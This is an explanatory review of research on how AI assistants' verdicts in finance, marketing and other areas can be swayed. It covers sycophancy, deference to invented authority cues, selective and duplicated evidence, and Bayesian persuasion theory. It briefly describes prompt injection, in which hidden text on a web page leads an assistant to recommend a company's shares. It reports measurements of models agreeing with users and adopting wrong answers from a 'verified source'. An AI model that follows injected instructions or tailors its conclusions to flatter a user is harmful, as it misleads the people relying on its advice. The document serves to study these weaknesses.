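# How AI assistants' conclusions can be swayed in marketing, politics, criminal investigation and finance

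## How an assistant reaches an opinion, and when influence becomes manipulation

An AI assistant is a language model that answers questions, often after searching the web or reading documents someone supplies. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People now ask assistants which laptop to buy, whether a politician's claim is true, who the evidence in a case points to and whether a company is financially sound. The answer depends on the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering, and much of that text comes from people who want a particular answer.

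Here, an "opinion" is a verdict, score, ranking or recommendation in a model's output. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the probabilities that models state as commitments in behaviour. If a model puts a claim at 70%, then at 95% after reading nothing new except the user's view, the change can be measured, whatever happened inside the model.

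### The stages of an answer

When a user asks whether a well-known company is a safe investment, the assistant's answer depends partly on what the model learned about the company in training. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for such leanings, using 427 companies from the S&P 500 index of large American firms. For each company, the researchers gave the model equal numbers of arguments for buying and for selling, every argument predicting a 5% rise or fall. They shuffled the order and repeated the decision ten times. Their score runs from 0 (five buys, five sells) to 1 (the same decision every time), and random choices would average about 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the quarter of companies with the highest market value and 0.67 for the lowest quarter, while GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same for both, at 0.43 and 0.40. Lee and colleagues interpret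 the pattern as a preference for large companies and suggest that the volume of writing about them is the cause. However, the score measures how consistent a model's decisions are, not whether they favour the company, so it can't establish a preference on its own. The developer controls training, and a company can influence it only indirectly, by adding to the public writing from which developers draw their training text.

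The wording of the question can also sway an assistant. Both the user and the business that runs the assistant control this wording, since the business can place standing instructions before the user's message. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotic simulations, keeping the facts fixed while slanting the question, a premise placed before it, or both. High accuracy on each wording separately did not guarantee stable answers across wordings. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports the classic framing effect from psychology, in which models chose a safe option more often when it was described as lives saved than as lives lost. In most of the models, the effect remained even when they could open extra cards of information. The same paper cites earlier work in which reasoning models, which work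 through a problem in text before answering, were largely insensitive to this kind of wording, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

Financial advice can also depend heavily on how users describe themselves. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that a client's self-reported appetite for risk largely determined the portfolios that leading models recommended, while age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash had little effect. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) took real people's repeated answers to a question about risk and measured how much the model's advice changed when only the answer did. Because a person's answer can vary from day to day, the same person can receive very different recommendations even when no interested party is trying to influence the advice.

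Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for documents and puts them into the context. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The system writes search queries, collects documents, picks out the passages most similar to the query, ranks them by credibility, recency and relevance, and gives the best ones to the model, which has to write one answer from passages that may contradict each other. For the company in question, these might come from an annual report, news stories, an analyst's note, a thread on an investors' forum and the company's own page for shareholders. Publishers, the search provider, the company and anyone able to push a page up the ranking can all change this input. Triedman and Shmatikov warn that whoever controls an authoritative source, or subverts the ranking, gains great power over the stance in the output. Retrieval alters advice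 even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *One Size Fits None*, web search made portfolios more diversified but also more alike across clients.

Some assistants keep notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. A note that the user is a cautious investor who dislikes debt could sway the assistant's opinion of the company before it begins any search. Users influence these notes through what they say, and can correct them where the product allows it. If the system also saves material from pages it has read, an outsider may be able to add to the notes too. Another drawback is that a stored note carries the user's answer to the risk question on one day into every later recommendation.

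The last step is the written answer. The business that runs the assistant may ask for a score out of ten or a plain "buy" or "sell", and the developer sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words. That randomness can affect the substance of the answer. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) used one request to get written advice and a second to convert it into amounts of money. When the same prompt went through both steps five times, most of the variation in the amounts came from the first step, where the model wrote new advice each time.

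### Four kinds of influence

The text the model reads can change its verdict in four ways, which differ in how much information they give the model about the company.

A good reason bears directly on the question. If audited accounts show that a company's debts due next year exceed its cash, the assistant's verdict on the company should become less favourable, whether the point comes from a bank or from an anonymous commenter who links to the accounts.

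A cue about the source attaches a name or rank to a claim, as in "A leading analyst considers this company safe." This sentence gives no facts about the company's debts or sales. It may still be useful evidence, because analysts are sometimes right and the model usually cannot redo their work. But anyone can easily write such a sentence, and the model often cannot check that the analyst exists or holds that view.

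Selective evidence can consist entirely of true statements. Five accurate articles about rising sales, with the article about a pending lawsuit left out, together give a picture that none of them gives alone. Checking each item for accuracy would not reveal what was left out. Triedman and Shmatikov varied the balance of arguments in their experiment on contested public issues, comparing answers given with no arguments in the context, with equal numbers on both sides, with three against one, and with one side alone.

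Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that the model follows as an instruction instead of reading as content. It is possible because instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text, with no secure boundary between them. For example, a web page about a company might look ordinary to a person but contain a hidden instruction that leads the assistant to recommend the company's shares, even though the instruction gives it no information about the company. Anyone who can place text where the assistant will retrieve it can attempt this, and companies have reportedly tried it on live assistants.

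The user is also a source. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user says or seems to want, so a user who remarks that the company looks rock solid may get a more favorable assessment than one who asks neutrally. Many researchers attribute this to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that affirm them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this explanation overstates the role of the wish for approval. They told four recent models (two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. On their account, the model treats the user's remark as more evidence and gives it too much weight. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) cautions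 in its subtitle that deference to a source and agreement with a user "are not interchangeable", so a good test measures them separately.

Influence becomes manipulation when someone with a stake in the answer arranges the input so that the conclusion moves further than the information justifies. Manipulation requires both the deliberate arrangement and the unjustified shift. An honest newspaper that labels its analyst "leading" may sway a model too much without manipulating anyone, and a company that gives an assistant its audited accounts is supplying a reason.

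### When a change of verdict is warranted

An assistant that never changed its verdict would be useless for questions about a company, whose circumstances change every quarter. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who revises her view of her health after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. She isn't flattering the doctor, because the diagnosis has changed the evidence she has.

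Shapira and colleagues show that stubbornness in a model can be mistaken for good judgment. They measured how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own, when half the suggested answers were correct and half were false. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the prompt credited the suggestion to a textbook, an expert, a tool's output or something else it called reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 resisted correct suggestions as well as false ones, so its low rate with users does not show that it is much safer than Sonnet 5. Prompts that told the models to resist the user also made them adopt fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources.

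The useful test is therefore whether the conclusion changed more than the new information warrants. Shapira and colleagues add that this must be judged by the support available when the model answered, not by whether the revised answer turned out to be right. A model can reach a false conclusion from credible evidence or a true one from an empty assertion. If it called the company safe because the audited accounts looked sound, it did nothing wrong even if the accounts later proved fraudulent.

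Probability theory determines exactly how far a verdict should move, given a starting belief and the reliability of the source, but nobody knows those quantities in ordinary conversation. Experimenters get around this in two ways. The first is to change something that carries no information, so the verdict should not move at all. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of options in both orders and found that the choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B, all older models. This method works only if the change really carries no information. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that two paraphrases can properly receive different answers if a reader could reasonably interpret them differently. For example, someone who asks "How risky is this company?" may well want a list of dangers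 that someone who asks "Is it safe?" does not.

The other way is to compare two sources of the same claim. Atwell and colleagues obtain a model's probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from an unnamed third party, and with the same prediction presented as the user's own. The change from the first probability to the second may be a reasonable response to another person's judgment. Any further change in the third comes from attributing the prediction to the user. They also ask each model how likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true and if it were false, and calculate from these answers what probability the model should have given. In most of the models that already moved too far, the user's opinion made the error significantly larger.

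An assistant also fails the test if it changes its opinion too little. Lee and colleagues tried to overturn their models' investment preferences with stronger or more numerous counterarguments, such as three counterarguments against two supporting arguments, and report that many of the models kept their first verdict.

### Measuring the movement

Measuring how far a model's opinion moves requires a baseline. In a blind condition, the model reads a text without being told who wrote it. The experimenter compares that answer with the one the model gives to the same text when the source is named.

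The flip rate is the share of initial answers that change after a cue appears, and it depends heavily on which answers are counted. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, first plainly and then with a sentence attributing one particular wrong option to an expert, a majority, another AI assistant or a student. GPT-5.4 picked the suggested wrong option in 21.4% of its valid answers, but that figure includes mistakes it would have made anyway. It switched to the suggested option on 10.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without the cue. This lower figure also needs careful interpretation, because some of the correct first answers were lucky guesses, and Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often a meaningless extra sentence produced the same switch. They also stress that a flip does not prove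 the model deferred irrationally, because it had no way of knowing that the expert was invented.

Counting flipped verdicts misses smaller changes, such as when an assistant still calls the company risky but softens the warning to suit a hopeful user. A shift in score captures these changes. Botas and colleagues use two language models as judges, which read each prompt and each reply and estimate the probability that a person writing those words would give to the claim. Botas and colleagues then measure how far the reply follows the user's stance within each claim. The scale is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), on which a move from 50% to 55% counts as 0.2 and a move from 95% to 99% as about 1.65, since the latter would take far stronger evidence. A Pander Score of 20 means that the model's expressed support moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, the leading developers'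 flagship models scored from roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The judges' estimates of the replies correlated with human readings at 0.77, which is good enough to compare models but leaves some doubt about any single reply.

The natural measure of influence on product recommendations is a change in rank, but it is also the noisiest measure. Search Engine Land describes a study in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro ran the study with a co-founder of Gumshoe.ai. *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*, published by Communicate Online, identifies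 Gumshoe.ai as an AI tracking startup, so one of the partners has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the variation may also come from differences between the volunteers' accounts. Even so, a brand's rise from fourth to second between two answers is very weak evidence that something influenced the assistant.

An assistant can give different answers to the same prompt even when a tester tries to remove chance. Models have a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable next piece of text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting on the model Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 pieces, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York"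 and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, and occasionally the tiny difference changes which word the model chooses. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Most people who test commercial assistants cannot change the servers, so they have to repeat the question. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, ten times under identical settings, and each setup's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. A three-point effect from a single run could therefore be due to chance. Ravikiran and Vohra ran each condition once, and their margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation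 between runs. This variation would hardly affect their largest result, a 66% flip rate for Gemma-4-31B when the cue names an expert, but it makes the 1.3% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the cue names another AI assistant hard to distinguish from noise.

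## What theory predicts for a reader who depends on interested sources

Bayes' rule determines how far a perfect reader would change a belief when the sources' reliability is a known number, as in the invented examples here. Economists have studied the harder case where the source chooses what to reveal and benefits if the reader reaches a particular conclusion.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 50% belief that a company is safe corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% belief to odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the starting belief is 50%, the new odds equal the ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

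### An analyst who may be paid

Suppose an assistant reads that an analyst considers a company safe. 80% of analysts are honest and reach the correct verdict 95% of the time, while the other 20% are paid to call every company safe. If the company really is safe, the chance of a "safe" verdict is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96. If it isn't, the chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. The ratio is 4, so an assistant that initially gave the company a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 80%. An assistant that forgets about the paid analysts would use a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and end at 95%.

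The move from 50% to 80% is rational deference, the shift that the source's actual reliability justifies. The further move to 95% is excess deference. On the log-odds scale, the justified shift is 1.39 and the total shift is 2.94, so slightly more than half of the movement is excess. A reader who stays at 50% is also wrong to ignore a verdict that usually comes from an honest person.

A label that anyone can attach loses its value as more paid writers use it. If half of the analysts are paid, a "safe" verdict should raise belief that the company is safe from 50% to only 65%. If four in five are paid, it should raise belief to 55%, and if all of them are, belief should stay at 50%. Any phrase that works well on assistants could lose its value in this way, because interested parties have a reason to copy it. Paid praise does not weaken criticism, because only honest analysts in this example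 ever call a company unsafe. One "unsafe" verdict is 19 times as likely for an unsafe company as for a safe one (0.76 against 0.04), so it should lower belief to 5%.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a related problem in which a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which one it is reading.

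An assistant almost never has figures like 80% and 95%, only a name or a title. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh a statement differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text authenticates that source. Giving a title some weight is reasonable if most people who sign as analysts are analysts, but the weight should shrink when the title is easy to fake. The same paper reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible. Bayes' rule also predicts this, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a belief of 30% to 63%, but a belief of 2% only to 8%. Even a reader who applies the rule perfectly is therefore easiest to mislead about things that already seemed likely.

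A model can know a source's record without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources and each source's history of accuracy, then swapped the histories. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source almost every time. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice whenever the histories were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B never did.

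### Ten articles by one author

Suppose the assistant finds ten articles that call the company safe, and all ten reproduce one analyst's text. They contain only one verdict, so belief should be 80%, as before. A reader who mistakes them for the work of ten separate analysts applies the ratio of 4 ten times and reaches odds of about 1,050,000 to 1, or a belief of 99.9999%. With only three copies, the same mistake produces a belief of 98.5%.

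Many real cases lie between copying and independence. Two reporters at the same press conference share a source, but one may catch something that the other misses. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they are pure copies. They count as 1.70 if the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, and as 1.27 if it is 0.6. From a prior of 50%, the justified belief is 86% for independent reports, 74% at a correlation of 0.3, 69% at 0.6, and 65% for copies.

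Shao and colleagues gave language models the same problems, with all of these parameters stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as the formula prescribes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three pure copies as about 2.9 reports. The strongest models can therefore do the arithmetic when the prompt explains how the reports came about.

Ordinary web pages carry no such explanation, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can recover it in general from the text of the reports alone. Three analysts might predict a default after examining audited accounts, payment data from banks and interviews with suppliers. Three others might write different, detailed arguments that all derive from one credit-rating report. The wording could look equally varied in both cases, although the first group has far more evidence.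 Bara also had a language model write reports on invented documents and combined them with a formula that assumed the reports were independent. With one report on a document, 94% of the formula's stated ranges contained the true value, but with 32 reports on the same document, only 26% did.

A reader can partly get around this limit by looking for shared mistakes. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) works through an example in which ten data sources list the capitals of American states. Independent sources may both give the right capital, but if two give the same wrong one, they have probably copied. One shared error in the example is about 49 times as likely if the sources copied as if they were independent. To use this clue, a reader must already have a good idea which answers are wrong, and that is often what the user has asked.

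Copies are common in the news that assistants read. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. They call this a lower bound because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' copies were left out. In a separate test, their software also missed all 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The researchers also gave four older models false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports. When three outlets carried the same text instead of one, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. It rose from 64% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference small enough to be chance.

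A perfect reader would treat three reports labelled as copies exactly like one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims when it saw a single report, but none when it saw three with a note explaining that they were reprints of one story. Most of that gap came from forcing the model to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims on a single report and still none with the note. Llama 3.2 and phi4 kept accepting most of the claims despite the note.

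The assistant's own software can also make one source appear as several. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), four copies of a single record moved model decisions by 9 to 52 percentage points. According to the paper, a retrieval system applies a rule for weighing evidence whenever it splits, duplicates or groups documents, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

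### Five good results out of ten

In the third example every document is accurate. A laptop maker runs ten tests of whether a new model is reliable. Five results are favourable, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five are unfavourable, each with a ratio of 1/2. The ten ratios multiply to 1, so a reader who sees all the results stays at 50%. A reader who sees only the five favourable results, and assumes they are the only ones, doubles the odds five times to 32 to 1, and their belief that the laptop is reliable rises to 97%.

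How much a perfect reader should believe after seeing the same five results depends entirely on how they were chosen. The two ratios imply that each test comes out well with probability 2/3 if the laptop is reliable and 1/3 if it isn't, and the rest of the calculation is counting possible outcomes.

| What the reader knows | Justified belief |
|---|---|
| The maker ran five tests and published all of them | 97% |
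| The maker ran ten tests and had room to publish only five | 81% |
| The maker ran either five or ten tests, equally likely, and published every favourable one | 66% |
| The maker ran ten tests and published every favourable one | 50% |

In the second row, the reader learns only that at least five of the ten tests went well. That would happen 92% of the time with a reliable laptop and 21% with an unreliable one. In the last row, the reader can work out that the other five went badly.

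### Why silence should count against the seller

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that hiding bad results does not help a seller when the buyer reasons about the seller's motives. In the paper's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can reveal or conceal each one but cannot misreport any, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something.

Suppose a battery test gives laptops a score from 1 to 4, all equally common, and some makers don't publish theirs. If buyers assumed that an unpublished score was average, at 2.5, makers with a 3 or a 4 would publish to show that theirs was higher. Buyers would then infer that any unpublished score was a 1 or a 2, so makers with a 2 would publish as well, leaving only the worst score unpublished. Milgrom's general result is that the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes that whatever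 he withholds is bad. The proof relies on a rational buyer's beliefs being right on average. If she is too optimistic about some concealed facts, she must be too pessimistic about others, and the salesman would have done better to disclose those.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows her the most favourable facts, and she assumes that none of the others is better than the worst she has seen. An assistant that receives a few passages from a search is in much the same position, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist.

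These results depend on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to withhold. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and pass for one with no results, so the buyer rates a poor product slightly too highly. Assistants are usually in this buyer's weaker position. If the context contains no battery test, the maker may have hidden one, the search may have missed one, or nobody may have run one. An assistant that treated every gap as a sign of bad results would be unfair to small firms about which little has been written. The theory also assumes that sellers are barred from lying, but a web page can contain invented test results.

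In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a well-informed, strategically sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing sources. Competition is not generally enough to make up for a lack of knowledge or strategic sophistication, but if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for either. Two election candidates come close to this condition, but two laptop makers may not, because neither gains from publicising a fault that both their products share.

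More sources do not always help even a rational reader. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, each sender may reveal less because others are also revealing information, which can leave the reader worse off than with fewer senders. An assistant can benefit from opposing evidence only if retrieval puts both sides into its context.

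### How a sender can sway a perfect reader

A sender who chooses the test can still influence the receiver's decision, even when reporting the results fully and honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further information she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses the investigation, but he must by law report its full outcome.

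The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the test and makes no error of reasoning. Yet she gains nothing from the test, because convicting everyone it flags produces 30 wrong verdicts, as many as acquitting all 100 defendants would. A perfectly accurate test would have produced 30 convictions and no mistakes.

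The judge's knowledge of the test limits the damage. If she took every finding of guilt at face value, the prosecutor could choose a test that finds everyone guilty and win all 100 cases. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) states the assumption that decision-makers understand how the information is generated. In the earlier working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) describe two settings where the sender is bound to full disclosure. One is a taste test held in public, and the other is an institution that makes the sender report every test and its outcome. A company that commissions five studies and publishes one has made no such commitment, and an assistant that reads the study may not learn that the other four exist.

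The prosecutor also benefits because the judge has only two options. The test leaves her average belief unchanged at 30%, because 60% of the time she believes guilt is 50% likely and 40% of the time she rules it out. If she instead had to state how likely she thought guilt was, and the prosecutor's reward rose in proportion to that probability, no test could help him on average. A business that asks its assistant for a plain "buy" or "sell" therefore gives interested parties an opening that a stated probability would not. But they regain that opening if users apply their own cut-off to the probability.

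### What experiments can test

In most experiments on source names, the model is not told how reliable the source is, so the size of a single shift in its answer cannot show whether its deference was rational or excessive. Stating the reliability makes it possible to tell. As the stated share of paid analysts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal reader's belief after a "safe" verdict falls from 80% to 55%, while a model that reacts only to the word "analyst" gives the same answer throughout. Other predictions can be tested without numbers. A title should count for less when anyone could have typed it than when the model can confirm it, and it should add nothing to a calculation that the model can check line by line.

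A copy of a report, labelled as a copy, should not change a model's conclusion, but a new independent report should. The sharpest test for selective evidence keeps the documents the same and changes only the account of how someone chose them. In the laptop example, the same five results justify a belief anywhere from 50% to 97%, depending on that account. A model that always reports 97% is treating the results as the full record even when they were selected, and one that always reports 50% is ignoring them even when they are the full record.

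Theory also predicts that an assistant's verdict will flip most often when the evidence is nearly balanced, because a small shift in belief is then enough to change it. A test that uses only clear cases will therefore make an assistant look harder to sway than it is. When two parties have directly opposed interests, adding the other side's evidence should undo much of the shift, even if the assistant has no information about either party's motives.

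## Experiments that change only the named source

In theory, an expert's name should influence a reader as much as the expert's record justifies, and a title that anyone can type should have less influence. Researchers test whether models behave this way by changing a text's stated source while keeping the text the same, a method called source framing. Some experiments use authority cues, words that attribute a claim to an expert, an official body or a verified source. Others change the author's nationality or replace a human author with an AI. The experimenters invent the attribution, and the model cannot check it.

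### Trivia answers from a "verified source"

*Authority Bias in Language Models*, published in September 2026 by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra of the research lab Lossfunk, tested eight models on trivia questions. Each question offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one on the same topic, and the model had to reply in one short sentence. Every question appeared in three versions. The neutral version had only the question and the two options. The other two began with a note attributing an answer to "the verified source", which was the right answer in the correct-source version and the wrong one in the wrong-source version. The flip rates here count only questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version.

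| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models lost between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Qwen3.5 changed its answer for the third colour of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and its answer for the planet that the moon Ophelia orbits from Uranus to Saturn. In both examples, the new answer stated the wrong fact without mentioning a source. The request for one short sentence left little room to mention one, but a user who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

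The result for OLMo-3.1 is less informative than its size suggests because the model did slightly worse than a coin toss without a note, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. The results for Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 are more worrying because both models answered over 90% of the questions correctly without a note. GPT-5.4 was much steadier in Ravikiran and Vohra's multiple-choice tests, with a rate of 10.1%. Kumar and Chopra chose free-form answers partly because they suspect that models detect that multiple-choice questions are a test and default to the correct option.

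Gemini-3.1-Pro is the exception, with a flip rate near zero. Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real difference because the same prompts changed the other seven models' answers. However, their software could read only 77% of Gemini's answers, compared with more than 90% for every other model, and the flip rate excludes the unreadable ones. A rate near zero could also mean that Gemini ignores every note, correct or not.

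Kumar and Chopra tested whether the strength of the wording mattered by varying the note while keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed. They used the five models whose weights anyone can download and inspect (two OLMo models, GPT-OSS, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5). All five switched to the wrong answer least often when "one source" suggested what the answer "might be", and most often when the note cited a verified source. Between these extremes, stronger wording did not always cause more switches. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time with the hedged note, 21% with an assertive note that named no source, and 66% to 67% with a verified source. Part of this rise is reasonable, since "might be" is a weaker claim than "is", whoever makes it.

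### Deference to sources and agreement with users

Developers already train models not to give in to users, and Kumar and Chopra tested whether this training also protects models from misleading sources. On 1,024 questions, they compared the verified note with a remark from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. For Grok-4.20, the note raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points and the user's remark raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the note raised it by 34.5 points and the remark lowered it by 3.1. GPT-OSS and Gemma-4 also followed the note far more often than the user. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

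These two cues differ in more than the speaker. The user hedges and speaks after the question, while the note is certain and comes before it. Kumar and Chopra then tested three models with both cues in the same format, with one field for the speaker and another for the claim. The gap between source and user fell from 86.5 to 38.9 points in GPT-OSS, from 58.8 to 26.5 in OLMo-3.1 and from 34.8 to 15.6 in Qwen3.5. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the wording. The rest cannot be attributed to the speaker alone, because the test compared a "verified expert source" with a "user" who claimed no expertise.

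Where the claim appears also matters. When Kumar and Chopra put it in a block formatted as a retrieved document, four of the open models gave the wrong answer 41% to 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 98% when it came directly before the question. The document format is closer to how an assistant that searches receives such a claim, although the test involved no search.

### Professors, physicians and students

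Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models respond to finer differences in rank. They gave 11 open models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added a line stating which answer a particular person favoured. For medicine, the people were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. They ranged from a high-school student to a professor for algebra, and from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel for law. Each person endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another. Including a prompt with no endorsement, each question had nine versions.

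DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and to 18.7% when a physician did. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 92.4%. The model also became more confident after the physician's wrong endorsements, spreading its probability less evenly over the options.

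Mammen and colleagues describe the first-year student's effect on this model as close to zero, but their full results show that a student's endorsement of the correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by 12.7 points. It also lowered accuracy by 8.3 points for Gemma-2-9B and 9.2 points for Gemma-3-12B. These drops are hard to justify, because an endorsement from a student who does better than guessing is at least weak evidence for an answer.

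Other results suggest that the extra line itself changed how models answered. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher on the same medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. The experiment didn't test an irrelevant extra line, so the effect of adding a line can't be separated from the effect of the student's endorsement. Comparing ranks with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing them with the plain question, and it supports the main claim that higher titles generally sway models more.

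Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method can't establish this. They read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason. On the algebra questions, this left all 11 models with an accuracy between 18% and 36%, and a model that inaccurate has good reason to follow a professor.

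Two of the same researchers returned to the medical questions in July 2026, in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026). The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and all four people suggested the same wrong option. When the suggestion came from the physician, accuracy was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Accuracy was higher when it came from someone of lower rank. It is unclear how far accuracy fell, because the paper describes these as questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, but also gives their accuracy without a hint as roughly 60%.

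Joswin and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found little effect of expertise. A user's stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%. They think the study's labels were too weak because they described a level of skill instead of naming a recognised title, often did not match the subject of the question, and came from the users themselves. This is plausible, but they did not compare the two kinds of label directly.

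### Removing a direction inside a model

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the internal processing that makes the models follow sources. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kumar and Chopra recorded activations for prompts with and without a source's endorsement, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the direction in which activations typically shift when a source endorses an answer.

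Removing a direction means deleting the part of an activation that lies along it. The formula is

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. The number α sets how much of that part to remove. If an activation had only two coordinates, (3, 4), and the direction were (1, 0), then h · v would be 3. Full removal, with α = 1, would leave (0, 4). The second coordinate stays as it was, so in principle the operation takes out one feature and leaves the rest of the model's processing alone.

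Kumar and Chopra tested whether a single process inside a model produces both deference to sources and agreement with users. They fitted one direction to each behaviour, then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. If so, the two removals should have had similar effects. The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the wrong answer | When a user gave it |
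|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
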